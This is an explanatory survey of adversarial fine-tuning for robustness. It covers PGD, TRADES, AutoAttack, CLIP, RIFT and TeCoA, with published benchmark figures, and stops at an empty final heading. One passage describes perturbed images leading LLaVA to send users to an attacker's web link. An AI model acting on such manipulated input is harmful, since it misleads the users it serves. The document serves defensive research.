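# Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models that were not trained to be robust

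## What adversarial fine-tuning is and how its results are measured

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts a pretrained neural network to a task while making it harder to fool. Pretraining is an expensive, one-time training run on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training much more briefly on data for a particular task. In adversarial fine-tuning, this second stage uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack algorithm has changed slightly to make the network err. Most of the research concerns image models.

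Training a network on adversarial examples from the start gives it some resistance to them, but takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Most public models have had only ordinary training. If a short adversarial fine-tuning run could make them resistant, nobody would need to retrain them from scratch.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error of an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They then shifted every value in the direction that would increase the error, by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. A person still sees a panda, but GoogLeNet labels the altered picture a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial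 Examples* (2017) notes.

An 8-bit image stores each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so they write the perturbation budget ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each original value by up to 8, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The perturbation δ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The norm doesn't limit how many pixels change, and usually nearly all of them do.

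Adversarial perturbations do much of their damage because small changes to many input values add up. Consider a linear model that scores an image x by the sum $w^\top x$. If the attacker adds $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the image, the score rises by $\varepsilon mn$, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\varepsilon = 1/255$ raises the score by about 590m, even though no pixel changes visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

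A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, which is set by the budget, and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute gradients through them.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who framed the problem as a minimum over a maximum:

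$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights θ, x is an image with correct label y, D is the distribution that the data come from, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

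Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it with the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

and runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
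3. Move every value by a step of size α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so all values move by the same amount.
4. Apply the projection Π: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, put it back at the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until K steps are complete. PGD-10 is PGD with K = 10.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the budget. The panda attack is a related method that takes only one step, and training on it works poorly at large budgets. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks at 8/255 overfitted to those attacks and showed no resistance to PGD.

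Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at 95.01% accuracy on unchanged images and 0.00% under PGD-20. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unchanged images, about eight points lower, and 45.8% under PGD-20 at 8/255.

The extra computation comes from step 2. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and updating the weights on the finished adversarial example needs one more pair. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes K+1 pairs, where ordinary training takes one. Shafahi and colleagues and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) both count it this way. The real factor can be somewhat lower, probably because attack steps need no gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment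 Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts training with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of a regular iteration.

### The TRADES loss

Classic adversarial training uses only attacked images, so there is no direct control over how much ordinary accuracy is lost. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) starts by splitting the error under attack into the ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

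Reducing one part of the error can increase the other. Their toy example is a line cut into strips of width ε, with the two classes alternating. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error.

Their loss, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the notation now common for it:

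$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the network's predictions on x and on the attacked version x′. It is zero when the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, and it needs no label because it compares only the network's own predictions. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. In the original method, the attack maximizes the divergence rather than the cross-entropy, and it starts from x plus a little random noise because the gradient of the divergence is zero at x.

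In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.53% to 50.64%.

### Backbones, heads and the ways of fine-tuning

A pretrained classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into class scores. A new task has new classes, so fine-tuning normally keeps the backbone and starts with a fresh, randomly initialized head. Methods differ in how much of the backbone they then allow to change. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared six, here in descending order of the number of weights that training adjusts:

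| Method | What training changes |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight in the backbone and the head. |
| Adapter | Small new modules in each layer, which squeeze the features into fewer dimensions, apply a nonlinearity and expand them again; also the head. |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | A correction to selected weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices; also the head. |
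| Bias-only | The constant terms that the layers add to their outputs; also the head. |
| Prompts (visual prompt tuning) | Extra learned vectors that join the image's own vectors at the input of each attention layer; also the head. |
| Linear probing | The head alone. |

LoRA can greatly reduce the number of weights that fine-tuning adjusts. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-8 correction to it needs two 768 by 8 matrices, or 12,288 entries in total.

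Researchers call the last five methods parameter-efficient. Hua and colleagues make any of them adversarial by keeping the min-max objective and taking the outer minimum over only the adjustable weights. The attack still runs through the whole network, including the frozen parts. A method that trains a fiftieth of the weights therefore saves storage and memory but still needs the K attack passes, and how much time it saves in practice has to be measured.

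### CLIP and distillation

Much of the later work starts from CLIP, which needs no new head. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ output vectors ("embeddings") in the same space. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

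The result is a classifier for any list of classes that someone can put into words. For each class k, write a text $t_k$ such as "A photo of a dog", and choose the class whose text lies closest to the image:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big), \qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the specific task. An attack changes the image until its embedding is closer to the wrong text. The texts stay fixed, so the classifier depends only on the image encoder, and making CLIP robust mostly means fine-tuning that encoder.

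Distillation is the other main route to a robust model for a new task, in the division that Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, use. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The basic loss is

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(g(x)/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

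where g(x) and $f_\theta(x)$ are here the raw class scores of teacher and student, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The temperature τ flattens those probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher finds plausible; the factor τ² keeps the gradients at a comparable size. A common variant matches features instead and minimizes the squared distance between the two networks' embeddings. For an adversarial version, the student receives the attacked image x′ while the teacher receives the clean x. The teacher then need not be robust itself, since no attack ever reaches it.

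### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Papers report two main figures, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot be measured directly, because no one can try every perturbation. Papers instead report the share of images on which a particular attack failed, and a better attack might have succeeded on some of those. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack used.

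*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how loose the bound can be. One weakness of plain PGD is that its fixed step size doesn't suit every network. Another is its use of the cross-entropy loss. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so the network looks robust under PGD but is no harder to fool than before.

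Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for the original CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and from 33.38% to 27.6% for a robust ImageNet model at a perturbation limit of 4/255. For one CIFAR-10 defence, it fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

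The gap between a model's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies too much to convert a PGD-10 figure into an AutoAttack figure by subtracting a constant. The gap tends to be small for plain adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one point for a 40-step PGD attack with a better loss than cross-entropy. It can be very large for defences that happen to disturb gradients. If one paper reports 50% under PGD-10 and another reports 45% under AutoAttack, readers can tell very little about which model is more robust.

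*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack, which was still a popular standard, for its fixed settings and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one. It is slow, so many evaluations use only about 1,000 test images. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling uncertainty of roughly three percentage points either way, which is larger than many reported improvements.

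### The usual budgets

The perturbation budget matters at least as much as the attack, and the usual budget differs by field. Much of the work on CLIP as a zero-shot classifier uses 1/255. For example, *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024) reports AutoAttack results at that size. The training and test budgets can also differ. *TIMA* (2024) examines a CLIP model trained with a budget of 1/255 and tested against larger attacks.

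Researchers usually test large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, against perturbations of up to 2/255 or 4/255. Many of these models, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP's image encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered a photograph of a busy city street by at most 4/255, which made LLaVA invite the user to visit a web link chosen by the attacker instead of describing the scene. In their tests, encoders fine-tuned at 2/255 kept more accuracy on unaltered images, but only those fine-tuned at 4/255 fully resisted such targeted attacks.

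Ngnawé and colleagues give 4/255 and 8/255 as the common perturbation limits for classifiers fine-tuned on a specific task. Hua and colleagues, for instance, train with PGD-7 and test with PGD-10, both at 8/255. At least on tiny images, attacks of that size can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 against their best CIFAR-10 model and showed people the images that fooled it. They estimated that this happens to roughly 10% of attacked images, which puts human accuracy at around 90%, so a perfect score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is not a sensible target.

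### Why the starting model is rarely robust

According to Ngnawé and colleagues, nearly all widely used pretrained models in public repositories are non-robust because robust pretraining is costly and developers tend to treat robustness as something to add later. The benchmark *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained backbones, of which five had robust pretraining, all on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

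Adversarially fine-tuning CLIP takes far less compute than adversarially training it from scratch. CLIP's original training ran through 400 million image-text pairs 32 times, or 12.8 billion image presentations. Adding a ten-step attack would multiply the image encoder's share of that compute by about ten. Schlarmann and colleagues instead fine-tuned the pretrained encoder for two passes over ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. Counting eleven forward and backward passes per image, that is about 28 million presentations, in line with their own estimate of 0.2% of CLIP's training compute. This difference explains the interest in making models robust after pretraining, even though several groups held in 2023 and 2024 that robust pretraining was indispensable.

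## 2019 to 2021: the first attempts to harden standard pretrained networks

In 2019, adversarial training normally started from random weights and was slow. Shafahi and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 training run of Mądry and colleagues at about four days on one graphics card.

The existing evidence that pretraining could improve robustness came from adversarial pretraining. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) trained a network adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10 for five epochs (passes over the training set). Accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 reached 57.4%, against 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch, and clean accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-100, the same method raised robust accuracy from 24.3% to 33.5%. Hendrycks et al. wrote that pretraining without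 an attack "does not provide substantial robustness", but gave no figures with that remark.

### A short adversarial phase after ordinary training

One early attempt to harden a normally trained network aimed to shorten training. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples built against its earlier versions. Examples from the early epochs caused few errors, which suggested that the slow attacks of that phase had contributed little. So they began with ordinary training and switched to adversarial examples once the loss flattened. For a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, this cut training from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 rose slightly, from 48.5% to 49.7%.

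Training schedules reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, as the network converges. When Gupta and colleagues switched from normal to adversarial training after that reduction, clean and robust accuracy were both worse. They concluded that training a network normally to full convergence and then hardening it was "not feasible".

Later in 2020, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong gave fully trained standard networks ten epochs of adversarial training in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*. The learning rate starts small, rises over the first few epochs and then falls quickly. The slow start is meant to let the network adjust to adversarial examples without losing what it has learned about ordinary images, and the fast decay is meant to limit overfitting. In a test of six schedules on one pretrained network, holding each learning rate for longer made the network more resistant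 to attacks on its training images but worse on test images.

The renewed rise in the learning rate may be why this worked where a late switch had failed, but neither paper isolates that factor.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 90 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 8 hours |
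| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adversarial from scratch | 62% | 20.50% | about 83 hours |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 68.15% | 23.29% | 8 hours |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

The tenfold reduction in training time assumes that a pretrained network is already available. Ordinary training of the CIFAR network adds about 12 hours, according to Jeddi and colleagues' figures. With that time included, the whole procedure still takes only about a quarter as long as adversarial training.

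The starting model also mattered. Robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 rose from 43.0% to 50.5%, and clean accuracy from 69.5% to 74.5%, when fine-tuning started from a ResNet-50 whose original training had used about a billion loosely labelled images. Full adversarial training on that many images was infeasible, so this result was an argument for hardening models afterwards.

Later results weakened the claim that fine-tuning beats full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, because they showed that the baseline was weak. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) showed that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. Stopping at the peak made plain PGD training as good as TRADES. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (2020) lists an early-stopped model at 56.80% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255. That is about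 five points above the fine-tuned network of Jeddi and colleagues, though the early-stopped model has a somewhat deeper architecture.

That paper also reports a similar shortcut with its own training method, which adds random noise to the attack steps. Fine-tuning a standard CIFAR-10 network for 20 epochs gave 52.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, apparently under the same PGD-20 attack, while full training with the same method gave 57.23%. In both comparisons, robust accuracy was roughly five points lower with the shortcut.

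Jeddi and colleagues also did not test any attack stronger than PGD. They believed that a model robust to PGD is robust to every other gradient-based attack, but the AutoAttack results from the same year contradicted this.

### Standard against adversarial pretraining

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, set out to show the value of robust pretraining, but their results also make a good case for the standard kind. They used self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by solving puzzles. In Rotation it works out how far someone has turned an image, in Jigsaw it finds the order of shuffled pieces, and in Selfie it picks the right patch to fill a gap. They ran each puzzle with and without adversarial examples, and followed it with ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. These are the results for full adversarial fine-tuning,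 tested with PGD-20 at 8/255:

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Fine-tuning epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (end-to-end baseline) | 84.72% | 47.22% | 99 |
| Standard, Selfie | 85.56% | 50.42% | 60 |
| Standard, Rotation | 86.66% | 50.95% | 45 |
| Standard, Jigsaw | 85.18% | 50.94% | 46 |
| Adversarial, Selfie | 86.02% | 51.05% | 50 |
| Adversarial, Rotation | 85.66% | 50.40% | 46 |
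| Adversarial, Jigsaw | 84.50% | 49.61% | 48 |

Chen and colleagues emphasized that adversarial Selfie pretraining gained 3.83 points over the baseline, but standard Selfie pretraining gained 3.2. For Rotation and Jigsaw, standard pretraining led to higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial pretraining, and it shortened fine-tuning about as much. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they provide no evidence that fine-tuning had to start from a robust model.

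The fine-tuning stage, by contrast, was decisive. Full fine-tuning on ordinary images left robust accuracy at 0.00%, even after adversarial pretraining.

Chen and colleagues chose which version of each network to report by its clean accuracy, and for the baseline that was epoch 99. The baseline's robust accuracy may have peaked before then, so some of the three-point gain could come from stopping earlier. Chen and colleagues also pretrained on only the CIFAR-10 training images, which may be why their gain was far smaller than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who had pretrained on the much larger ImageNet.

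### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

These experiments mostly hardened a network on the same images it was first trained on. In practice, people download an ImageNet model and adapt it to new classes. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) suspected that such a model also brings "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to classify ordinary images but that a tiny perturbation can erase or reverse.

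For each of seven datasets, they trained one ResNet-18, a small network, from scratch and compared it with another that was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Neither was adversarially trained. Six of the datasets contained photographs, and the seventh, Alphabet, contained shifted and noisy letters. The main attack was PGD-10 with ε = 0.5, which evidently means 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual ε for CIFAR-10.

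On Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, pretraining raised clean accuracy from 60.62% to 89.78% but lowered accuracy under attack from 40.23% to 15.7%. On CIFAR-10, pretraining left clean accuracy near 95.5% and lowered accuracy under attack from 57.33% to 1.34%.

The gap on Pets was much smaller under AutoAttack at the same 0.5/255, where the network trained from scratch kept only 5.61% and the fine-tuned one 1.04%. On Flowers the order reversed, with 3.48% for the network trained from scratch and 11.35% for the fine-tuned one. PGD-10 had probably overstated the robustness of the networks trained from scratch. They still did far better than the fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10 (18.61% against 0.41%) and Alphabet (99.69% against 0.00%). But at 2/255, PGD-10 reduced even the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch to 1.14%, so avoiding ImageNet pretraining does not protect a network at the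 budgets most researchers care about.

The evidence is stronger that fine-tuned networks inherit the weakness from the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues used only the original ImageNet model to compute universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that push most images towards a chosen class. When added to images from the new tasks, the patterns clearly hurt the fine-tuned networks but barely affected those trained from scratch. They also computed such patterns for the two Alphabet networks. The pattern for "A" shows the letter's edges for the network trained from scratch but looks like noise for the fine-tuned network, which still classified the noise alone as an "A" with 100% confidence.

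The proposed explanation is that a network with too little capacity for a hard source task relies on non-robust features, which fine-tuning then carries over, especially to dissimilar tasks. Larger networks did inherit less of this vulnerability. Averaged over the seven datasets, the attack removed 81.47% of clean accuracy for ResNet-18 and 69.12% for the largest network, WideResNet-101-2. An easier source task also seemed to help. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 instead of ten ImageNet animal classes, with 50,000 images each, reduced the loss on Pets from 77.56% to 57.85% of clean accuracy. However, CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, so task difficulty may not be the reason.

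Zhang and colleagues included adversarial fine-tuning only as a baseline for a method of their own, which required robust pretraining. Those baseline figures are the most relevant ones here. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 0.5/255:

| Dataset | Standard pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | Standard pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning | Both stages adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
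| Pets | 89.78% / 15.7% | 40.28% / 31.56% | 71.52% / 64.49% |
| NICO (objects in varied settings) | 94.27% / 28.33% | 91.55% / 80.89% | 82.61% / 76.68% |
| Flowers | 91.98% / 27.86% | 90.55% / 71.93% | 81.31% / 77.28% |
| Cars | 81.25% / 18.57% | 70.38% / 44.04% | 65.39% / 59.02% |
| Food | 78.93% / 22.30% | 70.35% / 52.77% | 67.54% / 58.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% / 1.34% | 80.68% / 74.53% | 90.88% / 86.93% |

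Adversarial fine-tuning removed much of the weakness inherited from the pretrained model, at least at this tiny budget. Starting from a robust pretrained model gave higher robust accuracy on five of the six datasets, but often lowered clean accuracy.

Pets was the exception, with clean accuracy falling by almost fifty points. Zhang and colleagues did not comment on the drop, but it later proved important. In 2025, Ngnawé and colleagues systematically tested adversarial fine-tuning from standard pretrained networks and named this kind of collapse "suboptimal transfer". In one of their runs, a standard ResNet-50 fine-tuned adversarially at 4/255 reached only 4.2% clean accuracy on Cars. The early successes on CIFAR-10 had not required the network to learn a new task during adversarial training.

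### Forgetting in language models

In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) attributed poor robustness to what a network loses from pretraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues attributed it to what the network keeps. Dong and Lin's team worked with BERT and RoBERTa, two models pretrained to fill in missing words. The attacks they considered swap words for near-synonyms, so the constraint is a list of permitted swaps instead of a limit on pixel changes.

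Dong and colleagues used a TRADES-style loss for adversarial fine-tuning. The model's weights moved steadily further from their pretrained values during training, and they ended further away when β, the coefficient on the robustness term, was larger. Dong and colleagues interpreted this as the model forgetting general linguistic features that would have helped it resist attacks. They acknowledged that the distance between weights is only indirect evidence of forgetting, and penalizing that distance directly gave mixed results.

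Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), compares features instead of weights. Let S be the features from the model in training, T the features from a frozen copy of the original, and Y the correct label. RIFT tries to maximize

$$I(S;Y) + I(S;T\mid Y)$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term asks the features to predict the label. The second asks them to preserve what the original model can tell apart among texts with the same label.

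Nobody can compute the second term exactly, so RIFT replaces it with a matching task. Take N texts of one class. For each text i, the model in training receives the attacked version and produces features $\hat s_i$, while the frozen model receives the clean version and produces $t_i$. The loss for text i is low when $\hat s_i$ matches its own $t_i$ better than those of the other texts:

$$\ell_i = \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f_y(\hat s_i, t_j)\Big) - f_y(\hat s_i, t_i)$$

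Here $f_y$ is a learned similarity score for class y, and RIFT averages the loss over the N texts. The frozen model is never given attacked text, which is also why a non-robust teacher can be used in adversarial distillation. RIFT matches features only within a class because matching across all texts would spread them evenly over the whole feature space, while classification requires a separate group for each label. Dropping this restriction lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews under the Genetic attack from 77.2% to 76.1%.

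Dong and colleagues tested on IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and SNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The Genetic attack evolves a population of altered texts, and the PWWS attack targets the words that matter most to the prediction. They ran each attack on 1,000 test examples.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Under Genetic | Under PWWS |
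|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| BERT, IMDB | Adversarial | 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| BERT, IMDB | RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | Ordinary | 94.9% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | Adversarial | 80.1% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | RIFT | 84.2% | 73.5% | 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | Ordinary | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| BERT, SNLI | Adversarial | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
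| BERT, SNLI | RIFT | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | Ordinary | 91.3% | 43.4% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | Adversarial | 87.1% | 82.6% | 79.9% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | RIFT | 87.9% | 83.5% | 81.1% |

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning itself, and RIFT consistently adds a modest 0.9 to 3.2 points. One clean accuracy figure is doubtful, because the paper reports 74.6% for adversarially fine-tuned BERT on IMDB in one place and 78.1% for what appears to be the same model in another. If the second figure is right, RIFT improves clean accuracy there by 0.2 points rather than 3.7. With either figure, RIFT's clean accuracy on IMDB is still more than ten points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, so if forgetting explains most of that loss, RIFT recovers only a little of it.

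Later work on language models used other methods. *ROSE* (2022), for example, filters out unreliable weight updates during fine-tuning and can be combined with existing defences. Forgetting became a central concern again from 2024, when researchers tried to harden CLIP while preserving its general knowledge.

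## 2022 to 2023: supervised adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had a fixed list of classes, and researchers tested their robustness on the same task they had used for fine-tuning. CLIP's users instead type in whatever classes they need, so nobody can adversarially fine-tune it on every task in advance, and fine-tuning it separately for each task would lose the advantage of a zero-shot classifier. This raised the question of whether CLIP could learn robustness from one labelled dataset and keep it on classes and datasets not used in fine-tuning.

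Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Two of them, Mao and Yang (2023), later explained in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* that the question matters beyond classification because vision-language models such as LLaVA rely on CLIP, which makes it a single point of failure. In their example, CLIP recognizes a photograph of a stupa, a domed Buddhist monument, but labels the attacked version a clock.

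Standard adversarial training does not fit the problem well. It adds a new linear layer to the image encoder and trains towards "one-hot" labels, which are lists of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With these labels, a husky is as different from a malamute as it is from a bus, and classes outside the list have no label. Mao and Yang argued that this protects the model only on the task used in training. They instead trained the model to bring the embeddings of attacked images closer to the text embeddings of their class names. Related names have related embeddings, so some of the protection might extend to names not used in training.

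### How TeCoA works

The method is called TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It trains CLIP's zero-shot classifier directly, with the text embeddings of the class names in place of a classification head. For an image x of class y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y) = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

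where φ and ψ are again the image and text encoders, $t_k$ is the text for class k, and K is the number of training classes. The temperature τ controls how strongly a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. This is ordinary cross-entropy with cosine similarities as the class scores, and as Schlarmann and colleagues show, it fits straight into the usual min-max objective. Training adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked image matches its correct text again. As in classic adversarial training, nothing in the loss directly protects accuracy on clean images.

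In full fine-tuning, every weight of the image encoder can change, but the text encoder stays frozen and so gets no protection of its own. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, attacked the class descriptions by swapping words. Under this attack, a TeCoA model fine-tuned on ImageNet kept 15.84% accuracy on ImageNet, only slightly more than the original CLIP's 13.65%. This weakness matters less where the classifier's owner writes the descriptions and an attacker can only supply images.

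The main training set was ImageNet. The example commands in the team's code repository, *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023), set a budget of 1/255 and two PGD steps of 1/255 each. Two steps of that size can move a pixel value across the whole permitted range, and training with them takes roughly a quarter of the compute of training with a ten-step attack. Others adopted this recipe, and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) still follows it. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses TeCoA as a baseline.

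### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have three dimensions and that the class texts have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "car". Let τ be 0.1. A photograph of a cat has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) before the attack and (0.6, 0.8, 0) after it. All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine between the photograph and each class text is the matching coordinate of the photograph's embedding.

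| | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "car" | Probability of "cat" | TeCoA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| After the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 12% | 2.13 |

For the clean image, dividing the cosines by τ gives scores of 8, 6 and 0, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-2}+e^{-8})\approx 0.13$. The attack swaps the first two scores, which raises the loss to $\log(1+e^{2}+e^{-6})\approx 2.13$. Training reduces the loss on the attacked image by changing φ until no perturbation within the budget can move the embedding that far towards "dog".

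*TIMA* measures the same movement with a "logit margin", the cosine similarity to the most confusing wrong text minus the cosine similarity to the correct text. Here the margin rises from −0.2 to +0.2, and the prediction becomes wrong when it crosses zero.

The temperature strongly affects how much a successful attack changes the loss. With τ = 1, the two losses would be 0.82 and 1.02, a small difference. CLIP's real cosines are much closer together than the ones in this example, and its temperature is about 0.01.

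### Results on unseen datasets

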